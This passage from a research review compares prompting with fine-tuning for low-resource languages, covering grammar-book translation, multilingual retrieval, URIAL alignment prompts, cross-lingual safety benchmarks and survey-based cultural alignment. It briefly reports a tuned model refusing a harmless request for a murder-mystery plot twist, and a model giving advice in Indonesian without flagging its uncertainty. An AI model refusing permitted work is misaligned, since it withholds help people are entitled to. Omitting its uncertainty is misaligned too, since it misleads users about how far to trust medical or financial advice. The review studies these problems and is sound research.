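More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a published grammar, though most have little translated text. *Machine Translation from One Book* put a grammar of Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, into the prompts of models that had not seen the language in training. The results suggested that the models could learn to translate from the book. But the grammar contains over a thousand translated example sentences as well as explanations, and the experiment did not measure their effects separately.

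*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) splits the book to find out which part helped. The table shows chrF++ scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 test sentences.

| In the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the book | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
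| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Up to five retrieved sentences for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The translated material scored nearly as well as the whole book for translation into Kalamang and slightly better for translation into English, with less than a fifth of the text. Retrieving sentences that matched the words to be translated gave the best score into Kalamang, with less than 1% of the text. The explanations alone beat an empty prompt, probably because they mention many Kalamang words with their meanings. Across all the prompts, scores closely followed the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues found that this share also accounted for the whole book's 3.6-point advantage into Kalamang.

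Gemini already had some ability in Guarani, and adding the grammar book lowered its score for translation from English. It scored 26.6 with no book, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with only the book's explanations, but 29.2 with retrieved sentences. For Nepali, none of these additions changed the score by more than a point.

Explanations were more useful for questions about grammar. When Gemini had to pick the correct Kalamang sentence over one with its words shuffled or swapped, adding a structured summary of the language's grammar to the translated sentences raised accuracy by up to 3 points.

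These results leave open whether a model fails to understand a rule or fails to find it among 80,000 tokens of linguistics. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Read it in Two Steps*, tested these possibilities separately with Zhuang, a language of southern China. They collected 109 grammar rules and, for each rule, several sentences that a model can translate correctly only by applying it. The prompt supplied the meaning of every word, so differences in the results could not come from vocabulary. For example, under one rule, adjectives follow nouns, so a model given *byoem* (hair) and *henj* (yellow) should translate "yellow hair" as *byoem henj*.

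| Added to the word meanings | Average BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 25.5 |
| An unrelated rule | 23.5 |
| The right rule | 45.7 |
| Two sentences that use the right rule | 60.2 |
| The right rule and two sentences | 70.2 |

The averages cover three open models and translation between Zhuang and Chinese in both directions. Two examples worked better than the rule they illustrated, which supports Aycock and colleagues. But adding the rule to the examples raised the score by another 10 points, so the models could use an explanation if it was the right one. When the models got only the rule, rewriting it as short pseudocode raised the score to 57.9.

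Finding the right rule was harder. Given all 109 rules at once, Qwen2.5-72B identified only about half of the ones it needed, although the list was 4,000 tokens long. When it checked each rule separately, it found 85–89%, but that takes 109 model calls per sentence. The examples in the table also reflect perfect retrieval, because the experimenters picked sentences that used the same rule as the test sentence.

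Ordinary sentences depend less on any single rule. Giving Qwen the relevant passages of the Kalamang grammar raised its BLEU score only from 12.0 to 14.6 for translation into English and from 39.9 to 43.8 for translation into Kalamang.

### Retrieving facts

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question, adds the best ones to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. If the collection is multilingual, the question and the passages may be in different languages, so the model has to read in one language and answer in another.

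Models find it harder to answer a non-English question from an English passage, even when the passage contains everything they need. *MLAIRE* (2026) paired non-English questions with passages of the same meaning, either in English or in the question's language. With the English passages, models answered substantially fewer questions correctly and were less likely to answer in the user's language. A search system that ranks passages only by meaning would rank the two versions equally, so it could lower accuracy by returning the English one. When both versions are available, returning the one in the question's language would be better.

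Models also seem to favour sources in some languages over others, but this is hard to measure. If half the retrieved documents are in English but 80% of a model's citations go to them, the model might favour English, or the English documents might contain more of the answer. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) criticises earlier comparisons of citation counts for this reason, and instead measures how citation accuracy changes when the language of the correct document varies. It finds that models favour documents in the language of the question as well as documents in English.

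That preference is sometimes reasonable. A person who asks in Korean may want Korean sources they can check, and on a local subject those sources may have the best information. The preference is a problem if the model ignores a better document because it is in another language.

The preference matters most when sources disagree. Suppose the Korean and English Wikipedia articles on a bridge give different opening dates. A model that sees both might give one date to someone who asks in Korean and the other to someone who asks in English. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) tested models with pairs of Wikipedia articles in different languages. The language of the question made little difference to the answers when the articles differed only in what they covered, but it made substantially more difference when they contradicted each other. The pattern remained in a smaller test on 100 questions, in which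 each model also received four documents from a web search. The extra documents generally lowered agreement with the expected answers, apparently because they gave the models more possible answers to choose from.

A retrieved document can also contradict what the model learned in training. According to *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), whether the model follows the document or its training depends on the languages of the question and the source. A model can therefore still give different answers in different languages even when retrieval adds missing facts. A developer could instruct the model to report the disagreement and name both sources, which would at least let users in either language see that the answer is disputed.

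## Can a prompt carry values and safety behaviour into other languages?

Most of the experiments so far measured whether a model's answers were correct. A developer who launches a chatbot in Basque also wants it to give useful advice, refuse harmful requests and avoid offending its users. Developers usually teach models to do this through SFT and preference tuning, mostly with English data. A prompt might replace that training in other languages, or at least help the English training carry over to them.

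### Three examples in place of tuning

Lin and colleagues tested in English whether a prompt can replace the training. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request to a base model. These start with a system prompt (general instructions for the whole conversation) that describes a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three sample requests and answers. One user asks about renewable energy, another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the third wants to hurt a friend who stole money. The answer to the third user sympathises, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to respond. All three answers imitate the style of a commercial chatbot, with an engaging opening, numbered points where they fit and a short summary.

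OpenAI models graded the responses to 800 ordinary requests and 200 that tested safety on a scale of 1 to 5. The average in the table covers safety and five aspects of quality, including helpfulness and factual accuracy.

| Model and method | Average | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, plain template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrieved examples | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 |
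| Llama-2-7B, tuned by Meta | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned by Mistral | 4.44 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B, tuned by Meta | 4.67 | 5.00 |

URIAL beat the official tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B on average, but not the tuned version of the weaker Llama-2-7B. Its three fixed examples worked much better than examples retrieved for each request from a collection of 800,000, so style seems to matter more here than similarity to the request. With eight fixed examples, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose to 4.97, while its other scores fell slightly. The tuned Llama-2-70B refused some harmless requests, including one for a plot twist in a murder mystery.

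In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, a test with a follow-up to each question and scores from 1 to 10.

| Base model | URIAL: first answer, follow-up | Official tuned version: first answer, follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49, 5.86 | 7.31, 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61, 6.61 | 7.37, 7.03 |
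| Llama-3-8B | 6.84, 4.65 | 8.29, 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71, 5.09 | 8.96, 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96, 5.04 | 8.96, 9.03 |

URIAL still did slightly better than the tuned versions on first answers with two models from the original study, but it fell well behind with the newer ones. Its follow-up answers were worse, probably because the sample conversations stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each sample, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

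Some of URIAL's success came from the settings used to pick tokens. With the same settings, including a temperature of 0, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The written rules in the prompt made hardly any difference, so most of the remaining gain must have come from the examples. Mismatching the questions and answers in those examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 5.69, whereas wrong labels could still help in the classification tasks described earlier.

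Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with SFT using the same data. For Llama-3.1-8B's first answers, 20 to 30 good examples in the prompt worked about as well as SFT on 2,000 or more. SFT was consistently better on follow-ups, even though its training data had none.

### URIAL in Spanish, French and Basque

In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) applied URIAL to languages other than English by translating its examples and the test requests, with people correcting the translations. They used Llama 3.1 8B, the European model EuroLLM 9B, and Latxa 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training on Basque. Quality here is the average of five scores, excluding safety.

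| Model and language | Quality: plain prompt, URIAL, tuned | Safety: plain prompt, URIAL, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, English | 3.45, 3.85, 4.62 | 1.95, 4.79, 4.93 |
| Llama, Spanish | 3.25, 3.79, 4.47 | 2.28, 3.69, 4.93 |
| Llama, French | 3.10, 3.75, 4.45 | 2.14, 4.88, 4.85 |
| EuroLLM, English | 3.78, 4.27, 4.29 | 2.08, 4.98, 5.00 |
| EuroLLM, Spanish | 3.13, 4.09, 4.46 | 2.70, 4.82, 4.99 |
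| EuroLLM, French | 3.06, 4.12, 4.43 | 2.18, 4.95, 4.99 |
| Latxa, Basque | 2.98, 3.99, 4.57 | 3.13, 4.39, 4.56 |

Ponce and Etchegoyhen conclude that the gap between URIAL and tuning is wider outside English. That is true of EuroLLM, but Llama's gap was slightly narrower in Spanish and French than in English. In Basque, URIAL improved Latxa's quality nearly two thirds as much as tuning did, and URIAL's safety score was not significantly lower than the tuned model's. Latxa's Basque pretraining presumably made this possible, since the model nearly always answered in Basque even with a plain prompt.

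Safety carried over well except in Spanish with Llama. The safety score there was 3.69, while the same prompt in French scored 4.88. Nothing obvious about Spanish explains the low score, so a developer would have to test a safety prompt separately in each language. Using 12 examples instead of three raised the Spanish score to 4.85, but using 24 made the answers worse overall.

Smaller models need tuning more than larger ones. With URIAL, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.70 for quality in English, compared with 4.20 for the tuned version. The URIAL-prompted model also kept writing until it reached the length limit in 13.4% of cases.

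A model that already follows instructions may also be a better starting point for a new language than a base model. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared ways of building a Basque assistant. Adapting a model that already followed English instructions worked better than teaching a base model both Basque and instruction-following. Basque text was essential, but English-only instructions were competitive with a mix of English and Basque ones. Much of the ability to follow instructions therefore seems to carry over once a model knows the language.

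### Safety prompts

Safety behaviour carries over less evenly. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a benchmark with 2,800 test items in each of ten languages, covering 14 kinds of safety problem, including insults, crime and mental health. The table shows the percentage of responses from two commercial 2023 models that were unsafe.

| Model | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Hindi | Japanese | Bengali | Average of nine languages without English |
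| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.0 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 21.0 | 37.4 | 15.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 10.3 | 21.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 17.0 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 18.7 |

For most of these items, Google Translate translated the responses into English and GPT-3.5-turbo then graded them itself. People agreed with 88.5% of the grades they checked. In a separate check of eight languages, human annotators found 7.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's responses unsafe, compared with 9.3% for the automatic grader. English was still the safest language by a wide margin.

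Some of these failures come from weak understanding rather than weak safety training. The hardest category for GPT-3.5-turbo required common sense about physical danger, such as knowing which of two ways to keep warm could hurt someone. A model that gets this wrong in Bengali may not have understood the question. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for reporting overall failure rates that mix these causes, and uses a statistical model to separate them.

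Wang and colleagues then instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to think in English and respond in the original language. Across three kinds of safety problem in four languages, this lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 16.8% to 9.7%. The rate fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. The test did not include Bengali, which had the highest rate.

The instruction contained no safety rule. It presumably worked by getting the model to apply its English safety training to requests in other languages, and the new responses resembled the model's English refusals. If so, it would do little for a model without such training. The test counted only unsafe responses, so it doesn't show whether the model began to refuse more harmless requests.

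Another option is to translate every request into English before checking it, but *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that translation can change or lose meaning that matters for safety. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) found that prompt-based defences in several languages were less effective on requests that combine text and images. Its explanation is that a prompt acts only on the input, while the risk may become clear only when the model combines the image with the text.

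### Choosing a system prompt for several languages

Developers of multilingual products would like one system prompt that works in every language. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 random system prompts, assembled from 10,000 short components, on three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. The tasks were exam questions, mathematics and moral judgements.

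System prompts in the language of the question gave slightly higher accuracy than English ones and made accuracy more even across languages. The differences were small enough that Zhang and colleagues still see a practical case for a single English prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to help, while giving it a role or a style tended to hurt.

Safety components had no significant effect on accuracy or consistency, which suggests that a developer can add a safety instruction without making ordinary answers worse. The study didn't test responses to harmful requests, so we can't tell from it whether these components make a model safer.

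A search program then improved the prompts by repeatedly changing their components and keeping the best versions, which raised the study's measures by 5–10%. A developer could run a similar search for safety, but the search would need a reliable safety score in every language.

A safety measure can have opposite effects in two languages. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) tested one such measure on simulated groups of AI agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. Its main measure of group behaviour improved by 1.84 standard deviations in English and worsened by 0.77 in Japanese. Two other models showed the benefit in English but not the harm in Japanese, so the reversal may be specific to Llama.

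### Training for safety in more languages

Training might close the gap where prompts can't. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tested this by machine-translating English safety data into other languages and tuning the base model Llama-2-7B on the results. They compared five high-resource languages, including English, with five low-resource ones. They also tested Meta's chat version of the model.

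The harmful rate in the table is the share of relevant responses that were harmful. The relevance rate is the percentage of all responses that were relevant. A response that repeats the request, for example, counts as irrelevant.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harmful rate: high-resource, low-resource | Relevance rate: high-resource, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual SFT | 57.4, 70.6 | 37.8, 28.2 |
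| Multilingual SFT and RLHF | 66.0, 78.0 | 33.8, 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6, 57.0 | 90.8, 36.8 |

The base model's harmful rate was roughly 80% in both groups, so all three versions improved more in the high-resource languages. SFT on data in a single low-resource language did not help in the low-resource languages either. Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining, which included very little text in these languages. Poor machine translations of the safety data could also have contributed.

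Meta's chat version had a higher harmful rate in low-resource languages, but most of its responses there were useless. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average share of responses that weren't useless suggests that about 21% of all its responses in these languages were harmful, compared with 32% in high-resource languages. The lower figure is not reassuring, because a model that learned to understand low-resource languages better without further safety training might give more harmful answers.

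More recent training experiments had better results, though in languages with more text. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model. In every training pair, the preferred answer refused a harmful request. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 that refused too little and tested them in 12 European languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

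| Safety training | 8B: higher-resource, lower-resource | 70B: higher-resource, lower-resource |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's official tuned version | 2.0, 18.5 | 1.6, 4.4 |
| English only, 2,889 pairs | 1.8, 3.3 | 1.2, 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages, 17,334 pairs | 2.6, 3.9 | 0.6, 5.2 |
| All 12 languages, 34,668 pairs | 1.1, 6.0 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| All except English, 31,779 pairs | 1.4, 2.9 | 1.2, 2.9 |

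Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone is not enough. The 70B results support this, but the 8B model was safer overall after English-only training than after training in all 12 languages. Even for the 70B model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the 12-language set was 12 times as large as the English one. It would have been fairer to use a 12-language set the same size as the English one, with 2,889 pairs in total. The test requests also came from the same process as the training data, so the models might do worse on other kinds of harmful request. Multilingual training did not lower scores on Global-MMLU, which suggests that the models did not start refusing everything.

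Other methods try to extend a model's existing English safety training to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes one that trains a model until its preference for safe over unsafe answers is as strong in other languages as in its best one. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to imitate its own behaviour in high-resource languages. The model was trained on four languages, and the paper reports stable gains across the ten tested, including low-resource languages not in the training data. Copying another model's refusals is riskier. The review cites an experiment in which ambiguous refusals from the teacher model raised the student's failure rate by up to 16.6 points.

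These methods assume that a model can connect a request in a low-resource language with what it learned in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal representations and found only a weak connection. Literal translations of harmful requests and versions adapted to the local culture had similar representations, but neither was close to the patterns linked to safety in English. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that this distance causes unsafe answers.

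The safety gap between English and other languages may already be small in the strongest recent models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models for safety from 0 to 1, once on English prompts and once on prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both times, so neither a prompt nor more training could improve their results on this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Since a quarter of the second set was in English, the model must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. For most models, though, language affected the score much less than the choice of model did, since English scores ranged from 0.20 to 1.00.

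### Using surveys to measure cultural values

In safety tests, researchers can often count a refusal as the right answer. Questions about religion, family or authority have no agreed right answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with survey responses from people in different countries. The most common source is the World Values Survey, which interviews a representative sample of adults in each country, typically about 1,200 people.

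In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2024, Tao and colleagues used ten questions from this survey and its European counterpart. A standard method turns a country's answers to these questions into a point on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The researchers put the same questions to GPT models in ten different wordings and averaged the resulting positions. The mismatch between a model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂) is the distance between the points:

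d = √( (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² )

According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), all five GPT models in the study gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, which tells the model to answer as someone from a particular country. With the later GPT models, this brought answers closer to the survey results for 71–81% of countries, but it did not remove the Western default.

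That percentage doesn't measure how close the model's answers came to each country's values. Suppose a country is at (−1.0, −0.5) and the model's default position is (1.5, 1.0), a distance of 2.9. If naming the country moves the model to (0.5, 0.5), the distance falls to 1.8. The country counts as improved, although the model is still on the opposite side of both axes. For the other 19–29% of countries, naming the country brought no improvement.

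A prompt can also include survey data. *Self-Alignment* (2024) puts a country's answers to some World Values Survey questions into the prompt as examples, then tests the model on others. It uses 237 two-choice questions and several languages. The examples give the model evidence about the country's values that it may not have learned in training.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

*CultureLLM* (2024) instead fine-tunes on survey answers. It takes 50 of the survey's 294 questions, covering every topic, and rewrites them by hand as questions and answers. Because countries sometimes answer very differently, the paper considers fine-tuning a separate model for each culture. A developer would then have to maintain many models, whereas cultural prompting needs only a different line in the prompt.

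Survey answers probably don't teach a model much about everyday behaviour. The fact that most people in a country consider obedience important in children, for example, isn't enough for a model to work out how to advise a parent whose teenager has left school. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that World Values Survey data lacked the context that models needed to apply values in other tasks. Its map of the answers' meanings also showed heavy overlap between distinct cultures, so training on the answers could blur the differences that the model was supposed to learn. Training one model on several cultures may cause further interference between them.

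Both prompting and fine-tuning can also turn an average into a stereotype. If 60% of people in a country say that religion is very important to them, a model that gives this answer every time it speaks as someone from that country matches the majority but never represents the other 40%. An average can also be a view that nobody holds. If half a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and half answers 10, the average is 5.5. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) compares answers question by question, on 260 questions in 13 topics, which preserves more detail than a single point on a map but still scores the model against a country rather than a person.

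### Speaking a language and sharing a culture

A developer might hope that prompting in a user's language will bring out the right values without naming a country. Testing this requires changing the language and the country separately. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) does so by assigning a model each cultural identity in turn and asking a standard set of 24 questions in 20 languages. If the answers stay the same when only the language changes, the assigned identity is shaping them rather than the language.

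The study chose countries whose main language is relatively exclusive to them, as Japanese is to Japan. This makes it easier to match languages with countries, but it excludes the cases where the difference between language and country matters most. People in Mexico, Argentina and Spain all write to a chatbot in Spanish, and someone who writes in English may live in Lagos or Dublin. A model that infers users' values from their language would treat everyone who writes in the same language alike. It would also misjudge many migrants and their children. Asking users where they live, or letting them state their preferences, would be more reliable.

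Models already express different values in different languages. The Decoder reports that in research Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, while in English and Russian it was more rigorous and questioned assumptions more. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* describes an example in which two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and Claude frames its assessment according to different values. Anthropic pointed to uneven training data, with some languages overrepresented in professional writing. The warmth in Hindi may therefore reflect the kinds of Hindi text available as much as what Hindi speakers want from business advice.

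### When safety and cultural fit conflict

Safety usually requires a model to behave the same way in every language, while cultural fit requires it to adapt. The two are compatible when culture affects only the tone or the examples. For example, a model can refuse to help with a robbery in both Japanese and English, but phrase the refusal more formally in Japanese.

They are harder to reconcile when people disagree about what is harmful. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (2026) points out that something acceptable in one culture may be deeply offensive in another, and that developers lack data on such differences. A joke about a king, for example, might be harmless in one country and a serious insult in another. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) distinguishes global harms from local ones and examines whether developers should train models to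 avoid each kind separately. A single English safety prompt would probably handle global harms better than local ones, because it can't list every local taboo and may impose taboos from the English-speaking world.

Benchmarks often avoid this problem by favouring one aim. To make XSafety suitable for all ten languages, Wang and colleagues removed items tied to Chinese culture, so the benchmark is a weak test for local harms. Zhang and colleagues count identical answers across languages as a success, even on moral questions, though they acknowledge that some answers may reasonably vary with culture.

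Survey-based scores can reward a model for expressing prejudice that safety training is meant to prevent. One of the ten questions behind the cultural map concerns whether homosexuality is justifiable. In a country where most people say it is not, a model scores better by expressing disapproval. Cultural prompting may therefore fail to shift a model's answers for some countries because of safety training rather than ignorance of their values.

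A model can reduce this conflict by describing a view without endorsing it. Someone planning a move abroad may need to know that most people in the new country disapprove of homosexuality, and a model can explain this without adopting the view. A system prompt could make the distinction explicit by stating safety rules that apply everywhere and adding the user's country as information about their circumstances. The model would then score worse for cultural fit on the survey tests, because they ask it to answer as a local person would.

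Differences in tone can also affect safety. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a blog post about the Anthropic research, reports that Claude tends to carry out requests in Indonesian without mentioning its own uncertainty. Even if Indonesian users prefer brief answers, they need to know when medical or financial advice might be wrong.

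## How does prompting compare with fine-tuning on the same model and task?

Most experiments so far compared prompts with other prompts, or one kind of training with another. PRETTY compared prompting with fine-tuning, and found that Llama2-7B translated about as well when given two starting tokens as it did after fine-tuning. To find out whether this result is typical, researchers need to test both approaches on the same model, with the same data, languages and test questions.

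A fair comparison also requires equal effort on both methods. Trying 24 prompts but only one training run unfairly favours prompting, while searching for good training settings but writing only one prompt favours fine-tuning. Equal access to data is harder to arrange. If a team has 700 labelled sentences in Tajik, fine-tuning can use all of them several times, but a prompt may have room for only a few. In a fair test, the team can at least search all 700 for the most useful examples to put in the prompt.

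The results of fine-tuning also vary greatly with the training material. A developer can train a model on solved examples of the task it will face, or on general material in the user's language in the hope of improving its performance on all tasks. Researchers call both methods fine-tuning.

### The survey's two tables

Qin and colleagues give one table of scores for trained models and another for prompts. The first uses XNLI, a test in 15 languages that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are some of its rows, as percentages of correct answers:

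| Model | Last stage of training | English | Swahili | Urdu | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-7.1B | Pretraining | 54.0 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | SFT | 51.1 | 39.2 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | Fine-tuning on the task | 81.4 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | RLHF | 65.4 | 49.6 | 44.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 84.9 | 70.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning on the task raised BLOOM's average by 18.9 points, while general SFT raised it by 0.8. In the survey's second table, which covers GPT-3.5-turbo on MGSM, the best prompting method, Cross-ToT, scored 32.1 points more than direct prompting. The larger gain doesn't show that prompting achieves more than training, because the models, tests and languages all differ. The scales differ too, since guessing scores 33% on XNLI and almost nothing on MGSM.

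GPT-3.5-turbo appears in both tables, but the survey includes neither a fine-tuned version of it nor XNLI scores for the translation prompts. The XNLI scores also partly reflect prompting, since a general-purpose model needs a prompt to answer the questions.

### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Some early studies gave both approaches the same examples but used different models. For *BUFFET*, Asai, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023) assembled 15 datasets covering 54 languages. They fine-tuned mT5-base (580 million parameters) and prompted ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows results on a representative subset of the languages. Scores are comparable only within a column because the tasks use different measures.

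| Model and method | Sentence pairs | Paraphrases | Common sense | Names | Writing questions | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mT5-base, tuned on a few examples in the target language | 35.0 | 47.7 | 44.1 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| mT5-base, tuned on English data and the same examples | 51.8 | 77.8 | 49.5 | 47.8 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| BLOOM-7B, prompted | 32.1 | 42.2 | 50.2 | 24.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
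| ChatGPT, instructions in English | 54.5 | 68.6 | 76.7 | 45.4 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT, instructions in the target language | 48.2 | 68.2 | 74.3 | 44.8 | 21.1 | 11.4 |

Asai and colleagues emphasise that prompted models often did worse than the much smaller fine-tuned one. However, the fine-tuned model had usually also trained on large English datasets for the same tasks. When it was trained only on the examples available to the prompts, it did worse than ChatGPT on all six tasks and worse than BLOOM on three. The early evidence for fine-tuning therefore largely shows the benefit of having a lot of English training data.

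Fine-tuning still helped most in the languages the large models were weakest in. In Aymara, an indigenous language of South America, ChatGPT did only slightly better than guessing on sentence pairs, and the fine-tuned model beat it by 13%. ChatGPT scored low on summaries because it often wrote a correct summary in English instead of the article's language. Giving the instructions in the article's language doubled the score.

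Razumovskaia, Vulić and Korhonen (2024), in *Analyzing and Adapting Large Language Models for Few-Shot Multilingual NLU*, asked how many examples training needs before it overtakes prompting. In their main tasks, taken from banking and hotel chatbots, models had to recognise what a customer wanted, from up to 62 possible intents, or pick out details such as dates. Small models needed 30 training examples to match or beat the prompted open models, and 50 to 100 to beat GPT-3.5. With 100 examples, the best fine-tuned model led GPT-3.5 on picking out details by 19.8 points in Marathi and 25.3 in Spanish.

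The lead was much smaller for recognising intents, and may not exist in every language. In one of the paper's tables, GPT-3.5 scores 58.3 in Spanish and 46.1 in Turkish, below a fine-tuned mT0 model's 61.7 and 51.6. In another table, for what seems to be the same set-up, GPT-3.5 scores 63.3 and 59.3, which would put it ahead. In Amharic, translating the input into English raised GPT-3.5's score from 19.2 to 32.3, above the fine-tuned model's 26.1.

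The prompts in this study had room for fewer than 30 examples, whereas some current models can take a thousand. Small fine-tuned models still have an advantage, though. *MELABenchv1* (2025) prompted 55 models in Maltese with at most one example, and they consistently did worse than smaller fine-tuned models. The gap was largest in tasks that required writing, the opposite of what *BUFFET* found for writing questions. In *BUFFET*, the fine-tuned model had only eight examples of that task in each language, which is very little to learn from. The best predictor of a prompted model's score in Maltese was how much Maltese was in its training data, especially the data used for instruction tuning.

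### How much of the gap can a prompt close?

When researchers test both approaches on one model, a ratio shows how much of the benefit of training a prompt achieves:

share of the gap closed = (prompted − baseline) / (tuned − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score with a plain prompt before fine-tuning. For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model identified the topic of 42.2% of Tajik sentences with a plain prompt, 54.9% when the prompt also contained a similar sentence with its English translation, and 69.6% after fine-tuning. The longer prompt raised accuracy by 12.7 points, which is 46% of the 27.4-point gap between the baseline and fine-tuning.

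These figures come from Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*. They tested 20 low-resource languages on three instruction-tuned models: DeepSeek 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Five of the languages use scripts that are rare in training data. The main task was to assign each sentence to one of seven topics, such as sport or health. Each language had 701 labelled training sentences and 204 test sentences. Always choosing the most common topic would score 25%.

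For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used IA3 instead of LoRA because it had done better in preliminary tests. They tried several learning rates and averaged three runs. For prompting, they tried adding an unlabelled training sentence with its English translation, an English translation of every word in the test sentence, or labelled examples in the same language. They used BM25, the search formula described earlier, to find training sentences that shared words with the test sentence.

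The table gives DeepSeek's accuracy in nine of the languages. The first five use rare scripts.

| Language | Plain prompt | Translated sentence | Word translations | Labelled examples | Fine-tuned | Gap closed by the translated sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nko | 13.7 | 43.6 | – | 45.1 | 32.3 | 161% |
| Santali | 17.2 | 45.6 | – | 35.8 | 24.0 | 418% |
| Tamasheq | 11.8 | 46.6 | 26.5 | 33.8 | 30.9 | 182% |
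| Dzongkha | 12.8 | 27.9 | 62.3 | 22.5 | 49.5 | 41% |
| Tigrinya | 18.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 76% |
| Jingpho | 26.5 | 57.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 76% |
| Tajik | 42.2 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 52.9 | 69.6 | 46% |
| Basque | 49.0 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 75.0 | 2% |
| Urdu | 59.8 | 59.8 | 60.3 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 0% |

The table omits word translations for Nko and Santali because they probably revealed too much of the answer. Li and colleagues had no usable translation system for these languages, so they made the word lists by matching the test sentences with their English versions. The prompt may therefore have contained most of a correct translation.

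A share above 100% means the prompt beat fine-tuning. Santali's share is as high as 418% mainly because fine-tuning raised the score by only 6.8 points, which makes the denominator small. The share becomes meaningless if fine-tuning lowers the score, so it should always appear next to the scores.

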